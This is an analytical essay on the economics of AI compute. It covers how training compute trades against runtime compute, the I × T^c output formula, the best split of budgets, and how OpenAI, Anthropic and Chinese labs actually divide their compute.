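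Loss is also only a stand-in for useful work. For a more direct test, Roberts and colleagues trained heavily overtrained models from scratch and compared them on actual tasks. These models consistently did better than models of the standard size across a range of fixed runtime budgets. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, although overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. But all of the models were tiny by current standards, and the tests counted any correct attempt as a success, which assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer.

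Overtraining can reduce the runtime compute needed for a given job only until the model reaches the minimum size that can do it. A developer who has gone from 70 billion parameters to 12 billion cannot make the same reduction again with the next training run. For c to stay near 1 over several orders of magnitude, larger models must also replace search, repeated attempts and long reasoning.

### Measured values of c

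The cleanest measurement comes from Jones, who trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and during training the models searched 64 positions before each move. Jones then had saved versions of the models play with searches of between 1 and 512 positions and rated their strength. On the 9 × 9 board, models with ten times the training compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the runtime compute to play equally well, which corresponds to c = 1.2. This relationship held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

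Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended this work and found that the exchange rate between training and runtime compute changed with the strength of play. For weak programs, one order of magnitude of training compute replaced a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude of runtime compute. For strong programs, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute replaced only 1.1 orders of magnitude of runtime compute, so c was about 0.7. Near perfect play, a larger network was not enough by itself, and the trade-off disappeared.

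Hex was one of several cases in their survey. The table gives the maximum training and runtime compute that each technique can exchange, in orders of magnitude. The last column divides the runtime figure by the training figure.

| Technique | Tested on | Training compute | Runtime compute | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Language | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
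| Pruning | Images | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, costly to check | Code | 1 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | Code | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

The overtraining figures come from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and the corrected constants give almost the same result. With 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute, Chinchilla could shrink by 0.69 orders of magnitude. Elsewhere, Villalobos and Atkinson give an example of overtraining in which 100 times the training compute brings a tenfold saving. This is impossible under the corrected formula, because the smallest possible model is only 6.5 times smaller than Chinchilla.

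In pruning, the developer trains a model, deletes the least important parameters, and trains the rest again, usually over many rounds. If each round removes 20% of what is left, shrinking a model to a tenth of its size takes about 4.5 times the training compute. Larger models gained more from pruning in tests, but Villalobos and Atkinson suspect this was because the models had overfitted their training data. They do not expect the pattern to hold for harder tasks or generative models.

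How much repeated sampling helps depends on how easy the answers are to check. Software can test programs and verify formal proofs automatically, so the user can generate a huge number of attempts and keep one that works. When a person has to judge the answers, they can review only a few, and extra attempts soon stop helping because the filter that selects those few does not always select the best ones. The six orders of magnitude in the last row is the least reliable figure in the table, because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated to twice the range of their data, and the gains from extra samples ran out on an easier set of mathematics problems.

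Combining techniques extends the range. In Hex, changing both the size of the network and the amount of search gave almost the sum of the two separate effects. Villalobos and Atkinson regard this as a special case, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They expect combinations to cover two or three orders of magnitude in most tasks.

Snell and colleagues gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra runtime compute on high-school competition mathematics, letting it either revise its answers or search among many using a second model that scored each step. They compared it, at equal total compute, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once.

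The small model's allowance follows from the FLOP counts. Suppose both models train on X tokens and the large one, with M times as many parameters, generates Y tokens over its lifetime. With the money saved on training and running, the small model can generate k times as many tokens, where

k = M + 3 × (M − 1) × X/Y

For M = 14 and X = Y, the small model can generate 53 times as many tokens as the large model. If the service runs long enough for Y to far exceed X, this multiple falls towards 14, where both models use the same runtime compute per question. Snell and colleagues found that on easy questions the small model still did better as Y grew relative to X. The larger training run therefore saved little or no runtime compute on those questions, and c was near zero or negative. On harder questions the large model did better once Y was large, and on the hardest ones extra runtime compute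 hardly helped the small model.

The design of the experiment probably makes c look too low. The large model trained on the same number of tokens as the small one, which is rarely the best use of 14 times the compute, and it got no help from revision or search. Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model for these methods. They sampled the small model 2,048 times on each question to estimate its difficulty, and left those samples out of the compute budget.

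There is less evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compares the runtime tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One model needed 111,300 tokens, and a model with one order of magnitude less training compute needed 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude more (MIRI gives 1.4).

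If both models use the same number of FLOP per token, c is about 1.2. But if their sizes follow the square-root rule, the weaker model uses 3.2 times fewer FLOP per token, so it uses only 4.5 times as many FLOP overall as the stronger model, and c is about 0.7. The comparison does not separate out the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts during training and the developer strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. Differences in this training may explain part of the gap between the two models.

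### One survey, two values of c

Epoch AI's estimate that c is around 1 rests largely on the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, who worked there. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save around one order of magnitude (OOM) of either training or runtime compute in exchange for increasing the other by "somewhat more than 1 OOM".

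In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, GovAI researcher Tadepalli (2026) cites the same survey for a lower value of c. He wanted to explain why the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than algorithms have improved. Part of the reason is that developers use extra training compute to make models cheaper to run. He estimates that increasing training compute by one to two orders of magnitude saves roughly one order of magnitude of runtime compute, which implies a c of 0.5 to 1. He attributes the saving to distillation and overtraining, although the survey's evidence comes from overtraining and pruning.

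The survey gives both values because it estimates each direction separately. A user starting from a typical 2023 model who wants to save one order of magnitude of training compute has to add one to two orders of magnitude of runtime compute in most language tasks, which implies a c of 1 to 2. A developer who wants to save one order of magnitude of runtime compute has to add one to two orders of magnitude of training compute, which implies a c of 0.5 to 1.

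These estimates are compatible because trading training compute for runtime compute, or the reverse, has diminishing returns. A modest increase in training compute can replace a great many attempts when a small model already makes thousands of them, but even a large increase saves little runtime compute when the developer has already overtrained a small model. Epoch AI's value of 1 applies to the middle of this trade-off curve, and Tadepalli's range applies to the part where developers add training compute.

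Forecasts that use the formula are about growth in training compute, so Tadepalli's range is the better starting point for jobs a model already does in one short answer. Higher values are plausible for jobs that take many attempts or long searches, such as writing code that must pass automatic tests. The bug-fixing company, whose model uses 200,000 tokens per attempt, probably has more to gain from a larger training run than a translation service whose model answers immediately.

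Training compute can soon grow beyond the range over which any of these values holds. If it grows fivefold per year, it increases by two orders of magnitude in less than three years, which is about as much as most techniques in the survey can trade for lower runtime compute. It is therefore doubtful that c stays constant for the same job over a decade, unless developers find new ways to use training to reduce runtime compute.

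### How large training runs are

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the record grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year after GPT-3. Companies may have since done larger runs whose size outsiders can't estimate.

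Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of roughly 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. Its earlier study, which covered all kinds of AI models up to May 2024, found that training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018. That estimate depends on which models are included, and it fell to 3.3 when Epoch AI added two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

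In a separate analysis, Epoch AI divides the growth in training compute into three factors. The number of chips per training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Multiplied together, these give 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 measured directly, because data on some of the factors are missing for many models. Run length cannot keep growing at this rate, because five years of 53% annual growth would turn a three-month run into one of more than two years. If run length stopped growing and the other factors kept growing at the same rates, training compute would grow by a factor of only about 2.7 a year.

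These figures count only each model's final training run. Media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Experiments help developers find better algorithms, so their effect in the formula falls mainly under software efficiency.

The final run has also changed. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula covers only pretraining. Epoch AI left the AlphaGo models out of its main estimate partly because most of their training compute went to simulated games, which it considered untypical of modern machine learning. Language models have since become more like the AlphaGo models, because reinforcement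 learning uses part of the training compute to run the model and generate attempts.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. To estimate how much improvement that should bring, tmychow compared eight Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5's benchmark results were at least as good as the trend among these models predicted.

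But GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Customers therefore had to get 10 to 15 times as much value from each token to match GPT-4o's value per dollar. Prices are an imperfect guide to FLOP because they include a profit margin, but a gap this wide probably reflects a much larger model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

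Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even with post-training included. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. If experiments are also counted, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

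Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to OpenAI's focus on post-training, which offered larger gains for the money at the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* had already found that some improvements made after training were worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. Before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would learn how to scale up post-training and that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

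GPT-5 does not show that c is zero or negative, because c describes the effect of more training compute with the same software, and OpenAI changed both. But it makes T harder to choose. If T is the largest training run so far, it stays at the level of GPT-4.5 or a competitor's larger model, even though OpenAI's customers are using a model that took less compute to train. If T is the training compute of the model in use, it fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, and software efficiency has to account for even more of the improvement.

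## The formula, its increasing returns and the split of compute it implies

Under the decomposition, AI output is proportional to I × T^c when software is held fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) derive this formula from two assumptions in *Train once, deploy many*. The formula explains why twice as many chips could do more than twice the work, and implies a best way to divide chips between training and running models.

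### Two assumptions and one formula

Let f(T, I) be the output of a company that spends I FLOP on running a model that took T FLOP to train. The linear-scaling assumption is that, for a given model, twice the runtime compute gives twice the output:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is output per FLOP of runtime compute, and so far it could be any function of T. The constant trade-off assumption determines its shape. If the developer divides training compute by x, the company can get the same output by multiplying runtime compute by x^c:

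f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

This has to hold for every T, I and x, always with the same c. Now choose any training run as a reference, call its compute T0, and set x = T/T0. The trade-off assumption replaces the company's model with the reference model and adjusts runtime compute to match. Linear scaling then takes runtime compute out of the function:

f(T, I) = f(T0, I × (T/T0)^c) = g(T0) × I × (T/T0)^c

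T0 and g(T0) are fixed numbers, so f is proportional to I × T^c, and no other formula satisfies both assumptions. (The essay sets T0 to 1. This shortens the algebra but, if T is in FLOP, compares every model with one that took a single operation to train.)

The same result follows from counting jobs. If a job of a given quality takes i(T) FLOP of runtime compute, the company can do I / i(T) jobs. Multiplying training compute by 10 divides i(T) by 10^c, so the number of jobs is proportional to I × T^c.

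### Doubling both inputs

Doubling both T and I multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI, which published the essay, illustrates this with four models. Model A uses 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^26 for running, and the others double one or both amounts. In the table, compute is in units of 10^26 FLOP and model A's output is 1. Epoch AI's example uses c = 1, and the last column repeats the calculation with c = 0.5.

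| Model | Training | Runtime | Total | Output if c = 1 | Output if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies, so it does twice the work. Model C has no more runtime compute than A, but with c = 1 its larger training run halves the runtime compute per job, so it also does twice the work. Model D combines the two changes and, with c = 1, doubles output per FLOP of total compute. With c = 0.5, a company that can make only one of the two changes would get more output from running more copies.

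The gain depends on many copies sharing one training run, which happens within a company but not between competitors. If five equal companies each train their own model, each run uses a fifth of the compute that a joint run could use, and the companies' combined output is lower by a factor of 5^c, or 2.2 for c = 0.5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing power used by five leading developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, and the five together used about 6.1 million. If they had pooled their chips and put the same share into training as OpenAI, the joint run could have been 3.5 times as large as OpenAI's. With c = 0.5 and the same software, that would have raised output per FLOP of runtime compute by almost 90%.

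### How well the assumptions hold

Linear scaling is a safer assumption than the constant trade-off, at least for a company that has plenty of separate jobs and keeps its chips equally busy as it grows. Increasing returns don't depend on the trade-off being constant. With linear scaling alone, doubling both inputs more than doubles output whenever g(2T) is greater than g(T). A constant c only ensures that every doubling brings the same gain.

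When overtraining is the only technique, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that each doubling of compute multiplies output by less than the one before. Suppose a developer starts with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and keeps the loss constant. Doubling training compute lets the model shrink to about 25 billion parameters, and if the developer also doubles runtime compute, output rises by a factor of 5.6. A second doubling of both shrinks the model only to 19 billion parameters and raises output by a factor of 2.7. A third shrinks it to 16 billion and raises output by a factor of 2.4. After that the factor approaches 2, which is what the developer would get just from running twice as many copies. Developers who already overtrain their models start further along this curve.

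### Where the increasing returns end

The derivation allows x to take any value, but measured trade-offs cover only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI therefore gives a version that needs the trade-off to hold only while the ratio T/I stays between two bounds, k1 and k2. With this version, Epoch AI aims to show that a company with 1/h of both the training compute and the runtime compute produces 1/h^(1+c) of the output.

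The proof first uses linear scaling to change runtime compute to T/k2, which puts the ratio at its upper bound:

f(T, I) = (I × k2/T) × f(T, T/k2)

Then it divides training compute by h and makes up for this with h^c times the runtime compute:

f(T, T/k2) = f(T/h, h^c × T/k2)

Linear scaling now lets us divide runtime compute by h^(1+c), provided that we multiply by the same factor outside the function:

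f(T/h, h^c × T/k2) = h^(1+c) × f(T/h, T/(h × k2))

The smaller company has the same ratio of training to runtime compute as the original one, so reversing the first step gives the result:

f(T, I) = h^(1+c) × f(T/h, I/h)

The exchange in the middle step must not take T/I below k1. It lowers the ratio from k2 to k2/h^(1+c), so h^(1+c) can be at most k2/k1, and h can be at most (k2/k1)^(1/(1+c)). The essay instead sets h = (k2/k1)^(1+c), which appears to be a mistake. If c is 1, k1 is 0.1 and k2 is 10, the essay's h is 10,000, and the exchange would lower T/I to one ten-millionth. The correct h is 10, which lowers it to exactly 0.1.

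The conclusion still holds after the correction. Each round ends with T/I at its original value, so the same argument applies to the next round. Two rounds with h = 10 cover a hundredfold change in size, and four rounds cover the 10,000-fold change.

But under linear scaling, the formula holds for every T, even with bounds on T/I. Output per FLOP does not depend on how many copies the company runs, so for any T we can consider a number of copies that puts T/I between the bounds. In the Chinchilla example, however, the formula needs an upper limit on T itself, because a job of a given quality requires a model of some minimum size, no matter how many customers the model serves.

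Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion by considering the compute needed per token. Suppose N chips could produce tokens at a rate proportional to N^a, with a greater than 1. For a = 2, a hundred times as many chips would produce 10,000 times as many tokens, so each token would take a hundredth of the compute. With enough chips, a token would take less than one FLOP, which is impossible because generating an original token takes at least about one operation. Epoch AI therefore applies the formula only up to some maximum training compute for each task, so that increasing returns last for a limited number of doublings.

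Most jobs will reach their limit long before one FLOP per token. Suppose the bug-fixing company's model uses 64 billion FLOP per token, like Kimi K2.6, so the 250,000 tokens for a good fix take about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. Suppose also that a model needs at least a billion active parameters to fix these bugs and must process at least 8,000 tokens to understand the code. The minimum is then 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP, a thousandth of the current figure. With c = 1, the company would reach that minimum once training compute had grown a thousandfold. At fivefold growth a year, that takes a little over four years, and with c = 0.5 it takes almost nine.

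### The best split of a fixed budget

Suppose a company can afford K FLOP in total, so that T + I = K. It wants to choose T to maximise (K − T) × T^c. At the maximum, a small change in T makes no difference to output, so the derivative is zero:

c × (K − T) × T^(c−1) − T^c = 0

Dividing by T^(c−1) gives T = c × (K − T), or T = c × I. Training should therefore get c/(1+c) of the budget, which is one half for c = 1 and one third for c = 0.5. This is because 1% more runtime compute raises output by 1%, while 1% more training compute raises it by c%. With c = 0.5, an extra 1% of training compute adds half as much output as an extra 1% of runtime compute, so training should get half as much of the budget as runtime.

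Ege Erdil derived the same rule in his 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, but he minimised the total compute needed for a given level of performance instead of maximising output. In his example, a developer spends 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) on training and 100 zettaFLOP on running the model. With c = 1, the developer can multiply training compute by ten and divide runtime compute by ten without any change for users, which reduces total compute from 101 to 20 zettaFLOP.

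Another of his examples has c = 2 and a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. If the developer divides the budget equally, a 26% increase in training compute allows a 37% cut in runtime compute, and the total falls to about 283 zettaFLOP. If training gets two thirds of the budget, its best share, the same change raises the total to about 315.

Modest errors in the split reduce output only slightly. The table gives output as a percentage of what the same budget would produce with the best split.

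| Share of compute for training | Output if c = 0.5 | Output if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 19% |
| 10% | 74% | 36% |
| 25% | 97% | 75% |
| 33% | 100% | 89% |
| 50% | 92% | 100% |
| 75% | 56% | 75% |

A company that isn't sure whether c is 0.5 or 1 can put between a third and a half of its compute into training and lose at most about a tenth of its output. Erdil concludes that neither training nor running models should take ten times as much compute as the other, because that would require c to be below 0.1 or above 10. His rule depends only on the value of c near the company's current position, so the trade-off doesn't have to extend over many orders of magnitude.

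The rule fails if the company can no longer trade training compute for runtime compute. Once a larger training run stops helping with the jobs customers need done, all extra compute should go to running the model, and the share spent on training falls as the company grows. Erdil considers this the most plausible way for his conclusion to be wrong.

### When a model serves for many months

Training compute is a one-off total, so the rule has to compare it with all the runtime compute the model uses between its release and its replacement. Villalobos and Atkinson note that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute, but that lifetime runtime compute often greatly exceeds training compute because the model performs many inferences.

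A simple language model uses three times as much compute per token in training as in service, so total training and service compute are equal when the model has processed three times as many tokens in service as in training. That ratio is best for c = 1, while the best ratio for c = 0.5 is six. With c = 0.5, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens should therefore process 90 trillion in service. The service with 300 million users and 110 trillion tokens a year would process that many in about ten months. If its owner expects to keep the model for two years, it should have paid for a larger training run.

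Erdil made this comparison with actual numbers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Models of the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion. The totals nearly match, although the calculation ignores that OpenAI serves models of different sizes and requests of different lengths.

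A company with a fixed number of chips usually trains its next model while it serves the current one. If it can do K FLOP a month, replaces its model every m months and gives training a share s, then T = s × m × K. Its monthly output is proportional to

(1 − s) × K × (s × m × K)^c

The best value of s is still c/(1+c), whatever m is. Waiting twice as long between models doubles the size of each training run and, for c = 0.5, raises output by about 40%. But customers then use an ageing model for longer, and the company benefits later from better algorithms.

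A company that rents chips with investors' money can train for future demand. Suppose c is 0.5 and the company expects its runtime compute to quadruple next year. Training its current model should then take half of next year's runtime compute, which is twice this year's runtime compute. Training therefore accounts for two thirds of this year's total instead of one third. Fast-growing companies may appear to use too much compute for training when they are dividing it sensibly over the life of the model.

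Price changes have a smaller effect. If chips deliver 1.37 times as many FLOP per dollar each year and a model does most of its work about a year after training, a dollar buys 37% more runtime compute than training compute. The rule then determines the split of spending, so for c = 1 the company spends equal amounts on both but gets 1.37 FLOP of runtime compute for each FLOP of training compute.

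Erdil's model also assumes that developers know demand in advance, and misjudging it can be expensive. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements. Anthropic gave this spending as the main reason for its return to an operating loss.

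### Training for profit

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how much training maximises profit for a company without competitors. Customers pay more per token for a better model, but the price falls as the company sells more tokens. The company chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t that it sells. Its compute costs

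(6 × n × d + 2 × n × t) / E

where E is hardware efficiency, in FLOP per dollar. The quality of the model depends on whichever of parameters and data is scarcer:

q = min(a × n^α, b × d^β)

In this theory a company never overtrains, because more data without more parameters adds nothing to quality. A better model is always larger and costs more per token to run. The theory therefore leaves out the tradeoff between training and runtime compute that produces Epoch AI's formula, and has no fixed best split. The ratio of training to runtime spending is 3d/t, which changes with the number of tokens customers buy.

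Hao and Merrill find that cheaper hardware usually justifies more spending on training, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly customers lose interest in further improvements. The parameter γ is higher when interest fades sooner. The most profitable training spending grows no faster than E^((1−αγ)/(1+αγ)), where E is hardware efficiency and α is about 0.3. If E doubles, this upper limit rises by a factor of 1.5 for γ = 1, 2 for γ = 0 and 3.6 for γ = −1. The limit guarantees that spending grows less than proportionally with E only when γ is above zero. Actual growth may be slower, and their plots show less than proportional growth even for γ = −1.

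They then compare the theory with recent trends. For γ = 0, their default, the limit on training spending grows 4.1-fold a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so they conclude that training is growing faster than is profitable. But the fivefold figure is in FLOP, while the limit is in dollars. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as many FLOP each year, as they assume, spending grew only about 3.6-fold a year, more slowly than the limit. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that companies are overspending, though it doesn't show that they spend the right amount either.

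Hao and Merrill reach a different result when training data are scarce. The amount of data then determines the best model size, and better hardware only makes the same training run cheaper, so training spending should fall as E rises. Epoch AI's formula doesn't include this limit, because it represents training compute as a single quantity and doesn't account for whether there is enough data to use it on.

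### How AI companies divide their compute

The formula concerns the training run behind the model in use, but companies mostly report spending on research and development as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, including $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research, and $1.8 billion on running models. The estimates rest on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which included projections for the rest of the year. The figure for running models probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models for its own products.

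Final training runs accounted for about 10% of the R&D spending. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text that a model generates), models that OpenAI never released and other research. The estimate for final runs is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a total of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion.

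If only final runs count as training, OpenAI put 21% of its combined training and runtime spending into training, which would be the best split for c = 0.27. If all R&D counts, the share is 74%, which would be best for c = 2.8. Neither number measures c, because experiments lead to better software as well as larger training runs, and their benefits can last for years.

The formula can include experiments as a third use of compute. Suppose 1% more compute for experiments eventually raises output by e%. The best proportions for running models, final training runs and experiments are then 1 : c : e. OpenAI's spending in 2024 was roughly 1 : 0.27 : 2.5, counting all R&D other than final runs as experiments. We can't tell from a single year's accounts whether that was a good split, because much of the resulting output came later.

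Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their compute spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its video models, though Denain and Wu could subtract only the final runs of these models and not the research behind them.

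Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu also point out that spending isn't proportional to FLOP, because chips often sit idle between experiments, while developers keep them busy during a final run. If OpenAI's other R&D made half as much use of its chips as final runs did, final runs would account for about 17% of R&D FLOP instead of 10%.

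Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and running models in 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites media reports that put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute that year at $16 billion. An even split would put about $8 billion in each category, so spending on running models grew more than fourfold from 2024 and R&D spending grew by about 60%.

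Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its compute spending nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the part spent on serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. The remainder in the table below is free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates at no more than 7% of the total.

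| Company and period | Compute spending | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 51% | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | at least 66% | at most 27% |

Anthropic says its customers consistently want more compute than it has available, so a lack of demand doesn't explain the low share of its compute that goes to them. It could have served more customers in 2026 by doing less research, and presumably it expects the research to be worth more in the long run.

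These shifts make it risky to estimate a company's runtime compute from its total compute. Assuming that Anthropic's runtime compute for paying customers grew as fast as its total spending would have made the estimate for the first half of 2026 about 65% too high. The same assumption would probably have made the estimate for OpenAI in 2025 too low.

The categories also don't match the formula's T and I exactly. Tom's Hardware groups Anthropic's internal use of Claude with R&D, but when Claude writes code for Anthropic's engineers, it uses runtime compute. Generating synthetic data also means running a model, although the data is then used to train another one.

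AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that both uses will grow at the leading AI company. It projects that 20% of the company's compute will go to external customers, 20% to synthetic data, 5–10% to running AI researchers, 20% to training runs and 35% to experiments. The first three purposes involve running models and would take 45–50% of the compute, but less than half of that would produce output for customers.

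## How algorithmic software enters the product

The formula I × T^c leaves out software, which the full decomposition represents by the single factor S. Some software advances reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, and others reduce the compute needed to run it. The two kinds raise output by different amounts, so a forecaster with an estimate of only one can't simply use it as S.

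### Two efficiencies and the exponent 1 + c

Training efficiency, a_T, doubles when a developer can produce a model of the same ability with half the compute. Runtime efficiency, a_I, doubles when a model of the same ability needs half the compute for the same job. Each multiplies the physical compute that it saves:

Y = (a_I × I) × (a_T × T)^c

The single factor in the original formula is therefore S = a_I × a_T^c, and its growth rate is

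g(S) = g(a_I) + c·g(a_T)

Doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the size of the training run, so it raises output by a factor of 2^c. Doubling runtime efficiency has the same effect as running the model on twice as many chips, so it doubles output. If one advance improves both by a factor of a, output rises by a factor of a × a^c, or a^(1+c). Software then enters the product with the exponent 1 + c, as chips do when a company doubles both its training and runtime compute.

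Suppose the bug-fixing company's developers find an architecture that reaches the same quality with half as many active parameters and the same training data. Training and running the model then each take half as much compute. If the company keeps its compute budgets unchanged, it can train a model that would previously have taken twice the compute, and run it with half the previous compute per token. With c = 0.5, its output rises from 1,000 fixes a day to about 2,800.

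| What doubles | Output if c = 0.5 | Output if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime efficiency only | 2 | 2 |
| Training efficiency only | 1.4 | 2 |
| Both | 2.8 | 4 |

Most published estimates of software progress concern training, and using them directly as S can overstate or understate its growth. If training efficiency triples in a year and c is 0.5, S grows 1.7-fold when runtime efficiency stays the same and 5.2-fold when it also triples.

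A company can apply a better method of running models to the model it already serves, but it benefits from more efficient training only after it trains a new model.

### What different advances improve

In July 2026, OpenAI reduced the cost of serving its GPT-5.6 models by improving its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. It had one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, look for work that the chips could skip, do in advance or do in parallel. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that this and other kernel improvements cut serving costs by 20%, which is enough for 25% more work on the same budget. Latent Space describes another runtime gain, from software that only adds text to the end of an agent's conversation, which lets the system keep reusing its KV cache.

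Better training data and better optimisers (the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each training step) mainly raise training efficiency. In small experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser, needed 1.87 times as much training compute as AdamW. The finished model has the same number of parameters either way, so each token takes the same compute to generate. A developer can use the saved training compute to overtrain a smaller model, but that gain comes from the training-runtime trade-off, and the exponent c already accounts for it.

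Mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K2.6, improve both training and runtime efficiency because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reviewed several comparisons with ordinary models and estimated that the design reduces training compute by a factor of two or less. They also consider it a substantial improvement at runtime. The two gains may differ, so a forecaster can't assume an exponent of exactly 1 + c even for advances that improve both.

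Reasoning models raise training efficiency but lower runtime efficiency. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but these models generate many more tokens per answer. With c = 0.5, an older model would need about 3.2 times as much runtime compute to match one with ten times its training compute. On jobs that the older model can do, reasoning therefore raises output per FLOP only if it uses less than about 3.2 times as much runtime compute. With c = 1, the limit is ten times.

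Some advances, such as the attention method FlashAttention, save time and energy without changing the number of operations a model needs. FlashAttention belongs in S if I and T measure what the chips could do at full speed. If I and T instead count the operations the chips actually perform, FlashAttention raises them, and including it in S as well would count it twice.

### Estimates of training efficiency

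Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much compute an older and a newer algorithm need to reach it. They call the ratio a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method takes 10^20 FLOP to reach some loss and a new one takes 2 × 10^19, the gain is a factor of five.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an early estimate by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later found faster progress on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Tadepalli quotes their estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months (95% range: 4 to 25 months), or fell 2.5-fold a year.

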